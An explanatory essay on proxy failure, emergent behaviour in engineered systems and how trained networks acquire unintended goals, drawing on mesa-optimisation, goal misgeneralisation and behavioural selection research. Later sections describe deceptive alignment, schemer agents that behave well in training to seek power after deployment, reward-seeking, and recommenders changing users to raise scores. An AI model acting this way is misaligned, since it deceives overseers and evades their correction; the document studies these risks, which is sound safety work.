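John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that all these cases have a common cause, "proxy failure", which also operates in brains, evolution and machine learning. A "regulator", such as an employer, has a goal but rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy, an imperfect measure of that goal. This creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

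The pressure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal. It does not require deliberate cheating. For example, some female fish prefer redder males, probably because the usual red pigments are a sign of good health, and males of some species have evolved other pigments that look similar and may take fewer resources to produce.

Regulators can rarely avoid proxies, because they cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of an action. For example, the editors of a scientific journal would like to publish only reproducible findings, but *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that information about reproducibility does not exist when they make their decisions.

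Proxy failure is often only partial, and other pressures can limit it. If a company's targets lead its staff too far from what customers will pay for, the company loses money and may go bankrupt. John and colleagues therefore expect worse failures where there is no competition. They repeat a story, probably invented, about a Soviet factory that made millions of useless tiny nails when the authorities counted nails, and one gigantic nail when they weighed them. But competition rewards profit, which is also a proxy, because a profitable company may still harm people who are not its customers, for instance by polluting a river.

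John and colleagues also suggest that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems, because there are more ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. If they are right, greater complexity makes forecasters more confident that agents will depart from the regulator's goal but less able to predict how.

The journal published the article with 20 commentaries, some of which question how far the idea extends. One objection is that people successfully use proxies in everyday rules of thumb, perhaps because the people who set the rules and those who follow them want the same thing. This suggests that the two conditions are not enough to make a proxy fail, and that proxies fail mainly when interests conflict. Other commentators deny that some of the biological examples are proxy failures. One disputed example is the race of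 newborn opossums to their mother's pouch, where 18 newborns in one observed litter competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed as a proxy for health and the newborns' unusually strong forearms as a way of exploiting that proxy. A commentary on drug research accepts that chemists came to rely too heavily on how strongly a molecule binds to a single protein, but doubts that every narrow measure in science creates a pressure that makes that measure worse.

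A more serious problem is that the theory can explain almost any result. Its supporters can say that the pressure was strong if a proxy fails, and that something held the pressure back if it survives. To make a real prediction, a forecaster must say in advance where the failure will be greatest. In the 1970s, for example, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that test scores would lose their value as a measure of education once they became the goal of teaching. If he was right, scores should rise faster on a test with rewards attached than on a test of the same subject without them. In the 1990s Kentucky began to reward schools for their results on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that the state's gains in mathematics were several times larger on that test than on a national test that carried no rewards.

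## How well have engineers predicted unplanned behaviour in the systems they build?

Engineers have an advantage over biologists and economists because they choose the parts of their systems. If they cannot predict what one set of parts will do together, they can sometimes switch to a set whose joint behaviour they can prove in advance.

### Robots that build to a plan

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes small climbing robots that build a structure out of bricks without a leader. A program called a compiler turns the user's design into a map, which gives the final height of every stack of bricks and the direction robots may travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot carries the same map and follows the same rules, but can detect only nearby bricks and robots.

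A robot carries a brick along a permitted route until it reaches a stack that is still too low. It adds the brick only if the stacks just before this one on the route are taller or already finished, and the stacks just after it are level with it. (The second condition does not apply to a neighbour whose final height differs so much that robots never walk between the two.) Suppose the plan is a row of three stacks with heights 1, 2 and 1, and the first brick is in place. The row grows like this:

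1, 0, 0 → 1, 1, 0 → 1, 1, 1 → 1, 2, 1

When the row is 1, 1, 0, the middle stack still needs a brick, but the rule forbids adding one because the third stack is not level with it. If a robot ignored the rule, the row would become 1, 2, 0. Robots can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so they could no longer step down from the middle stack to the third to finish the job.

Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following these rules always complete the structure, however many take part. The robots never block their own routes, leave a gap they cannot fill, or reach a point where the rules forbid every remaining addition. If a stack cannot grow yet, the reason is always an unfinished neighbour, which may itself be held up by another unfinished stack, and so on. Because the routes contain no loops, this chain must end at a stack where a robot can add a brick.

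In one demonstration, someone added and removed bricks during construction, in ways consistent with the rules, and the robots kept building without needing a special response. The group therefore works toward the finished structure despite disturbances. But the designers chose this goal, and each robot stores a description of it, unlike an ant in a foraging colony.

The guarantee requires a valid map, which does not exist for every structure. Finding one can also take a long time, and Deng, Hua and colleagues report in *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective* that the original compiler performed poorly on larger structures. Above all, the proof assumes that robots keep a safe distance apart and carry out every movement correctly. When Werfel and colleagues had one robot build a three-brick staircase ten times, they had to reset it six times in four hours because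 of problems including a low battery, dust on a sensor and a fall. The robot turned correctly on top of a brick in 236 of 240 attempts. If such errors are independent, only about 19 percent of jobs that require 100 turns would be free of turning errors.

### A swarm of a thousand robots

Also in 2014, Nagpal and other colleagues programmed 1,024 robots, each about three centimetres wide, to arrange themselves into a shape chosen by a user. Four stationary robots marked the starting point. The others moved around the edge of the group, calculated their positions from their distances to at least three neighbours, and stopped inside the shape. The researchers proved that the shape would form under idealised conditions. The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, without human intervention.

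The idealised models did not predict everything that happened while the robots were forming shapes. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Moving robots bumped into the waiting group and carved sharp edges into it, which caused more collisions. Small errors in position warped the finished shapes. When the researchers had about 100 robots form the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the robots packed together in different patterns. The forecast was correct about the overall outcome but did not cover these details, as one would expect if goals are easier to predict than exact behaviour.

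Rare faults are hard to predict from smaller swarms. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of motor failure during a run, at least one robot will fail in about 3 percent of runs with 30 robots, the size of an earlier prototype, but in 64 percent of runs with 1,024. One stuck robot can block all the robots behind it. The researchers therefore programmed the robots to monitor their neighbours, so that a stuck robot could restart its motors or signal to others to go around it. In the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*, Nagpal says that a simulation "can only go so far" and that tests with real robots helped the team recognise failures that occur in large groups.

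### Parts that work alone but fail together

Most engineers have no such proof for the systems they assemble, which often include parts designed by other people. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) collects cases in which computer systems did something unwanted that was hard to predict from their components. One is the capture effect in early Ethernet networks, where several computers shared a cable. If two computers transmitted at once, their messages collided, and each waited a random number of short intervals before trying again. The wait was 0 or 1 intervals after one collision, 0 to 3 after two in a row, and 0 to 7 after three. When a computer transmitted successfully, that computer's collision count was reset.

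Suppose computers A and B both have many messages to send, and A wins the first contest. At the next collision, A chooses 0 or 1, while B chooses a number from 0 to 3. A goes first with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8; otherwise they collide again. If A wins, B must choose from 0 to 7 at the following collision, and A's chance of going first rises to 13/16. One computer can therefore monopolise the cable for a while, even though both follow the same rule.

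Engineers could have calculated this in advance if they had thought to ask. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student comments on Mogul's article, objects that such cases look like ordinary design errors, because programmers can usually see the whole system, unlike ants and drivers. The objection is convincing for two computers on a cable but less convincing for the internet, which no single person designed.

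In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby also suspects that "emergence" is mostly a name for our ignorance, but he tries to identify what engineers don't know. Even if they prove that every component meets its specification, they may have overlooked a property that matters for the whole system. In Ethernet capture, for example, the cable still carries messages but does not share its capacity fairly. Engineers may also have overlooked an interaction. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a network in which a message to all computers reached a cable with no terminator and was reflected. The computer at the other end treated the reflection as a new message and forwarded it to everyone, and the cycle repeated as fast as the network could carry it.

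Telephone companies encountered the same problem when they added features to their lines. Call waiting alerts a customer to a second call, and call forwarding sends it to another number when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but if a customer has both, a second call triggers both, and the right response depends on the customer's preference. With 20 features, engineers have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check.

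A similar failure can occur between artificial agents that pursue their own goals competently. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed two simulated agents on opposite sides of a doorway, each with a target on the other side. Each gained 50 points for reaching its target and lost one point per step. The researchers worked out or trained each agent's behaviour separately, so both took the shortest route. They arrived at the doorway together and blocked each other permanently, which anyone could have foreseen by drawing both routes on one map.

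### Unexpected behaviour and unexpected goals

These failures were unexpected, but they do not show a system steering towards an unexpected goal. If someone briefly disconnects computer A, B can capture the cable, and nothing in the network works to restore A's advantage. If one of Altmann and colleagues' agents starts a few steps further back, both get through the doorway, and neither returns to block the other. The many surprising breakdowns in engineering are therefore weak evidence that complex systems develop surprising goals. Mogul's cases also cannot show how often engineers predict correctly, because the article collects only failures.

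Programs that evolve designs are a closer comparison with neural networks, because selection shapes what they produce. An engineer writes a fitness function, which scores each design. The program copies the best designs with small random changes, scores the copies and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the results to stories in which a genie grants exactly what someone asked for. In one case, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move over land, so the program scored them on their average speed. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over instead of walking.

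Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

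Sims's creatures achieved the written target by an unexpected method. Ofria's population did something closer to pursuing an emergent goal, since copying rates kept rising even though Ofria had set out to prevent this and then blocked the first way around the test. This happened over generations, and no single organism needed to seek anything. The rise was predictable from the selection pressure, because faster copying still benefited any organism that could pass the test, but Ofria did not foresee how the organisms would pass it.

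Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers in the field, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. They also warn that readers tend to overestimate how predictable a result was after hearing the explanation. The same warning applies to the Ethernet calculation above.

### A recommendation system that gains by changing its users

A program that recommends articles can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by changing what they like or driving some of them away. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Suppose a program correctly predicts 90 percent of clicks by people who read only about football and 60 percent of clicks by people with varied tastes. If it has 50 users of each kind, and all of them click equally often, it is right 75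 percent of the time. If its recommendations then turn 20 of the varied readers into football readers, its accuracy rises to 81 percent, even though it is no better at predicting either kind of user.

A program trained only to predict a user's next click gains nothing from changing users in ways that show up later. But developers sometimes add meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the program learns, for instance by running several copies and keeping those that perform best over a longer period. This process can select copies that have made their users easier to predict, even if the stated objective stays the same.

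Krueger and colleagues built small tests of whether a learning method exploits such an incentive. Meta-learning sometimes did, and so did Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action. In a simple simulation of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users. The researchers could prevent this in their tests by moving copies of the learner between groups of users during training, so that no copy kept the users it had changed.

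The researchers identified a reward the designers had not intended, predicted from this selection pressure that some learning methods would exploit it, and found that they did. But the methods failed the tests only sometimes, so knowing the incentive was not enough to predict what a particular program would learn. Because the users were simulated, the experiments do not show that any commercial recommendation system manipulates people this way.

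### Finding hazards before an accident

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however careful their operators are. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a valve stuck open. A control room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators were misled about the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

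Perrow's theory predicts which types of system will have such accidents, but not how or when they will happen. Like Steinhardt's thesis, it can be criticised as circular, because Perrow had no precise measure of complexity or coupling.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers Perrow too pessimistic, developed a method for finding dangerous interactions during design. Older methods typically start with a component's failure and trace its effects. In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out how the system's controls could allow them. For each command, they consider what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for the wrong length of time.

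Leveson often uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that sensors in the legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. No component had broken. An analyst using STPA would ask what could make the software shut down the engines in flight, and might well discover the signal. But this is easy to see after the crash, so the example does not show that STPA would have found the problem in time.

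Comparisons between the methods have given mixed results. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with two traditional methods, but STPA took beginners longer. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and a component-by-component method to the same car collision-avoidance system and found broadly similar hazards with both. Neither study could establish how many hazards all of its methods missed, and a longer list does not necessarily predict accidents better.

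### Making systems easier to predict

Rushby regards Perrow's diagnosis as close to his own and suggests limiting how components can affect one another. Engineers can prevent one program from writing to another's memory or monopolising the processor, and can add monitors that shut down a component when it violates its requirements. They could then more safely combine what they have proved about each part. The building robots benefited from a similar restriction. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) describes an earlier version in which every robot followed the same single-file path, so robots could easily tell where bricks were already in place and which robot had priority.

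Rushby also considers giving components more autonomy so they can adapt to unexpected events. This loosens the coupling between them but makes the whole system harder to design, because intelligent components may act against the system's goals. His example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its pilots responded wrongly to a temporary loss of speed readings.

Restrictions inside the software also do not control how parts of a system affect each other through the physical world. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks had no designed connection. In 2000 a tyre burst during take-off from Paris, and a piece of it struck the wing and ruptured a tank.

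## How can a trained neural network acquire a goal it was not given?

Developers choose what to reward when they train a neural network, but many different networks could earn the same reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined the possibility that training produces a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal nobody wrote into it.

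"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares thousands of lines of play before it moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

Training is an optimiser too, because it searches for weights that score well on the base objective, the quantity the developers chose to reward or minimise. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser. If it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective guiding its search is the mesa-objective. Developers do not write the mesa-objective. Training scores only the network's outputs, so any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs during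 training can persist.

### When training favours search

Many tasks don't require search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, because a fixed rule has to work in all of them, while a search can find a good action for each one.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Training can apply a total amount of optimisation *P*, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible behaviours. It spends *f*(*x*) of this on building a search that contributes *x* halvings whenever the network runs. It divides the rest among *N* situations, each of which needs different behaviour:

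optimisation per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000, and building a search that contributes 10 to each situation uses 100 of it. With 5 situations, each receives 1,000 / 5 = 200 without the search and 900 / 5 + 10 = 190 with it, so the search isn't worth building. With 50 situations, each receives 20 without the search and 18 + 10 = 28 with it, so it is. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are questionable. The model suggests that variety favours search, but developers can't use it to work out how much variety is too much, because *f*(*x*), the contribution of a search that uses *x* to build, is unknown for real networks.

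Pressure for simplicity should also favour search, since a short program that can solve any maze may take up less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Large networks have more room for a search, and memory lets them store intermediate results. A network is less likely to learn search if computing time is limited, or if a search is already built into the system by hand, because it then gains less from learning one. Training may fail to find a search that would help, because it changes the weights in small steps and a search may be useless until most of it is in place.

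### How a wrong goal can look right

A mesa-objective can agree with the base objective throughout training and diverge from it later. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment and illustrate it with cleaning robots. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot, whose goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, cleans floors because that is where the dust is, until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil in a potted plant instead.

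A more unusual robot might aim to reduce the amount of matter in existence, and clean because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It would stop cleaning once it learned that vacuuming only moves the dirt. Its behaviour would be especially hard to predict, because it could change even if the robot's goal and surroundings stayed the same. A network might also pursue a rough version of the base objective because it cannot represent the exact one. Or it might understand the base objective but pursue it during training only as a means to some other goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

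They expect that training will often produce such substitutes, or proxies. Many goals can fit the same training data, and some of the wrong ones will be simpler than the right one. A proxy can also reduce the computation the network needs, because the network can pursue something easy to detect without calculating how each action affects the base objective.

### How a network differs from a colony

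An ant colony's rate of foraging results from contacts among thousands of ants. In a neural network, a single training signal adjusts all the weights to improve the same score. The weights have no interests, so nothing in training corresponds to the conflict between a queen and her workers over the brood. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimiser is a network running a search, not an agent inside the network.

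In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt (2023) conjectures that groups of neurons could come to act like agents and preserve themselves, as compulsions seem to preserve themselves in patients who resist treatment. This is possible, but if a group of artificial neurons preserved itself at the expense of the network's score, training would tend to change those neurons' weights. The group could probably last only if it improved the score or did it little harm.

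### Evidence that networks learn to search

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation to arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found learned search in several small or specialised networks.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, so a network had to work out the rule from the earlier items. Suppose that a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, and each number is the previous one multiplied by an unknown *k*. We can measure the error of a guess by:

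error = ½(2 − *k*)² + ½(4 − 2*k*)²

If we start by guessing *k* = 0, the slope of the error is −2 − 8 = −10. One downhill step of size 0.2 changes the guess to 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, so we predict the next number is 2 × 4 = 8. The simplest networks learned to do almost exactly this kind of calculation on lists of numbers, afresh for every sequence and without changing their weights. Deeper networks behaved as if they were taking several steps.

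*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simple one-layer transformer learns this method during training if the starting points of the sequences meet a certain condition. Recovering the true pattern requires a stronger condition, so a network can learn to optimise and still get the wrong answer.

These networks fit the definition of a mesa-optimiser, but their mesa-objective is to reduce prediction error, much like the base objective. They also search for a rule that fits some numbers rather than a way to change the world. However, one result resembles a wrong goal. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks a new task consisting of separate questions, each followed by its answer. The networks also linked each answer to the next question, because every item in training had depended on the one before, and this made their predictions worse.

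Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The designers had not given the agent a planning program. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. These predictions traced routes between boxes and targets. The agent built the routes from both ends and revised those that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

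To test whether the plans guided the agent, the researchers altered its internal activity to remove a short route and suggest the start of a longer one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8 percent of tests and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6 percent. Random alterations of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of tests, respectively.

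Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally accompanies it. They used about 22,500 hard puzzles that the network had solved. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy from the network's internal activity before the first. When the researchers disrupted the activity on the square where that second move would land, the network became much less likely to find the right first move, with an average effect large enough to reduce a 50 percent chance to 13 percent. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

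However, the network doesn't always play the winning move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which one of the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the network tended to play something quieter instead. When the researchers counteracted the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. Someone who had found the look-ahead and correctly identified its purpose would still have mispredicted all of these moves. The parts of a network can evidently favour different outputs, although nothing in this study suggests that any of them preserves itself, as Steinhardt's conjecture would require.

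None of these studies shows a network planning towards a goal its developers did not intend. The Sokoban agent plans to put boxes on targets, and the chess network looks for winning moves. The researchers might also have missed a plan for another goal, because they looked for plans that served the intended one. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles the network failed to solve, partly because they would not have known which line of play to look for. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

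### Two goals that earn the same reward

A network can learn a wrong goal without learning to search. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and walks to one end. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a coin and 0 if it doesn't. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end. A network might learn to walk to the coin or to walk right. Both rules earn 1 in every training level, so the reward does not favor either. Which one the network learns depends on which is easier for that kind of network to learn and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

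If we then put the coin at the left-hand end, the first network still earns 1, but the second earns 0. The second network still walks competently, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this effect in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent on many levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

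The agent still collected many coins by accident. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive. A developer who only counted the coins collected could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get them and often failing.

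Langosco and colleagues then varied how often they placed the coin at random during training. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. A little variety did not help as much in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

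After the CoinRun agent failed, its goal was still unclear. It might have learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. The training system also includes a "critic", which guides the agent's learning by estimating future reward. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The agent and its critic had therefore learned different proxies for the same reward.

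In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of tests. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, so no one could have predicted this choice from the reward alone.

### Wrong goals beyond video games

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gathers examples from several kinds of training. It defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model achieves that goal well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

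In one simulated world, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters hit it. It could collect shields for protection. It was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Its training had included some evidence against this habit, since only apples earned reward, but the habit reduced its reward very little while monsters were around. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly.

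Another agent earned reward for chopping down trees, and it kept learning as it worked. The trees grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. The agent's own growing skill had changed its environment, without anyone moving it to a new one.

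The language model Gopher showed a similar effect without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave it ten example conversations about sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model prompted the user for the missing values before answering. When they asked it to work out 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?"

One striking example is an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following an expert partner. When researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following the new partner, although it could observe that it was losing points. The agent came from an earlier project that had not set out to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation.

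In most of the other cases, the researchers deliberately made two goals coincide in training and then separated them. These cases prove that a correct reward can lead to a wrong goal, but they do not show how often that happens in practice. They also look easy to predict in hindsight, but in ordinary training a developer may not know which of many coincidences matters.

### Choosing training levels that expose a wrong goal

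Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a way to find the important levels automatically. It relies on regret, which is the best reward anyone could earn in a level minus the reward that the agent earns. Suppose that the coin in our corridor is on the left in 1 percent of training levels:

| Rule | Reward, coin on right | Reward, coin on left | Average reward | Greatest regret |
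|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walk right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Standard training aims for a high average reward. Walking right comes within 0.01 of the best possible average, so training may stop there. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the agent's greatest regret. It searches for levels where the agent has high regret and uses them more often, so it would keep putting the coin on the left until the agent learned to go there.

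Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with nearly the smallest possible regret will also perform nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the levels considered. They also prove that standard training does not guarantee this when the revealing levels are too rare.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, standard training produced agents that went to the corner unless at least about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1 percent of the levels had it elsewhere, and some succeeded with even fewer. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, standard training needed only about 1 percent of the levels to have the cheese off the dish. Together with the 2 percent in CoinRun, these results suggest that developers cannot rely on one percentage being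 safe for every task.

One regret-based method did worse than standard training in a game where agents used keys to open chests. It estimated the best possible reward from the agent's past results, but the agent had seldom done well in the revealing levels, so the estimates were inaccurate. The method worked when the researchers supplied the exact best reward. Most versions also failed if the revealing levels never came up, though one could succeed by editing ordinary levels into revealing ones.

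With this approach, developers don't need to guess in advance which wrong goal a network might learn, but they need situations that could expose it and a reward that is correct even in unusual situations. They can meet these requirements in a maze, but meeting them for a chatbot would be much harder because nobody can calculate the best possible answer to every question.

### The comparison with human evolution

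Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people today use contraception. People want food, company and sex, which usually helped our ancestors leave descendants, but few care how common their genes become. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimiser and the human brain to a mesa-optimiser.

Evolution could not easily have made people care about their genes directly. Early humans had no way to discover DNA, so they would have needed an inborn idea of it. A child would also have had to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children 20 years later. Pain is a simpler way to make children careful.

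The comparison shows that selecting for an outcome can produce a capable being that does not seek that outcome. A forecaster who understood natural selection could have predicted that people would want sex, but not that they would invent contraception.

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that evolution and gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, act on different things. Evolution selects genomes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's desires develop through a lifetime of learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly. Pope therefore thinks that training a network is more like one person's learning than like evolution.

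Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained mind failing in a new environment. People who use it learned their desires in the modern world, not in the Stone Age, so they are more like new networks trained on different data than like the CoinRun agent.

These differences make evolution a poor guide to how often training will produce wrong goals. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted the difference between selecting DNA and selecting weights, and they did not expect their analogy to survive close scrutiny. A defender of the analogy can reply that learning within a lifetime also produces proxy goals, as when people come to want money for its own sake. CoinRun provides a stronger reply, because gradient descent adjusted the agent's weights directly and the agent still ignored the coin in new levels. We therefore no longer need evolution to show that training can produce a wrong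 goal.

Unlike early humans and the CoinRun agent, language models can read about what their developers want. This may help a model learn the intended goal, but it may also help the model learn what earns approval.

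## What theories predict the motives that training will produce?

In CoinRun, seeking the coin and running right earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not determine which goal a network would learn. Predicting the goal requires a theory of how training selects between such alternatives. Researchers have recently developed two such theories for language models. The behavioural selection model starts from the training signal, and the persona selection model starts from the text that a model learns to predict.

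### Motives that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict that training will keep the computations whose behaviour causes training to keep them. For example, if a robot earns reward for picking up litter, training strengthens computations that make it more likely to do so. They call a computation a motivation if it favours actions that the network predicts will bring about a particular outcome. They use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network contains anything like a human desire.

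Their main example is a coding agent, a language model that writes software with little supervision. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that reviews the work. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of what the agent's actions lead to, which in simplified form is:

actions → tests passed and reviewer's score → reward → influence after training → long-term power → distant goals

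We can find out whether training favours a motive by locating its target on the graph and asking whether pursuing that target also increases the motive's influence after training. A motive to get reward easily meets this condition, because reward produces influence. A motive to fill the distant future with paperclips also meets it if the agent is competent. Such an agent earns as much reward as it can for now, because it can make the paperclips only if this motive survives training.

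Some targets are not on this path, such as the reward recorded in a log file. If an agent wants to raise that number and the easiest way is to pass the tests, training favours the motive. But training doesn't favour it if the agent can simply edit the file, because the edit leaves its real reward unchanged.

Suppose a task has ten tests, but one of them is faulty and rejects correct code. The reviewer gives up to five points and takes one off if the agent admits that a test failed. The developers want correct code and an honest report:

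| Motive | Tests passed | Reviewer's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers intended | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Get reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Make paperclips in the distant future | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Pass every test and please the reviewer | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last three rows illustrate the three outcomes that Mallen and Shlegeris consider equally fit. An agent may seek reward or something close to it, such as influence itself. It may be a schemer, which wants something beyond its training and behaves well to get it, much like the deceptively aligned networks Hubinger and colleagues described. Or it may have a patchwork of narrow motives, each of which may matter only in certain situations, that together earn full reward.

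The three agents behave identically on this task but could behave very differently later. If developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something plainly harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the tendency away. A schemer would probably refuse, to avoid being found out. After deployment, the reward-seeker would probably keep following whatever incentives were present, while the schemer would try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. The patchwork agent might behave much as before, or do something strange in situations that none of its motives fit.

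### What equal fitness leaves open

As a rough illustration, suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the reward it earns. The three fittest motives then grow at the same rate. If scheming starts with a tenth of the influence of reward-seeking, the ratio will be the same after a million rounds. Selection favors none of the three, so the outcome depends on which motives the network was inclined towards at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris call these inclinations implicit priors.

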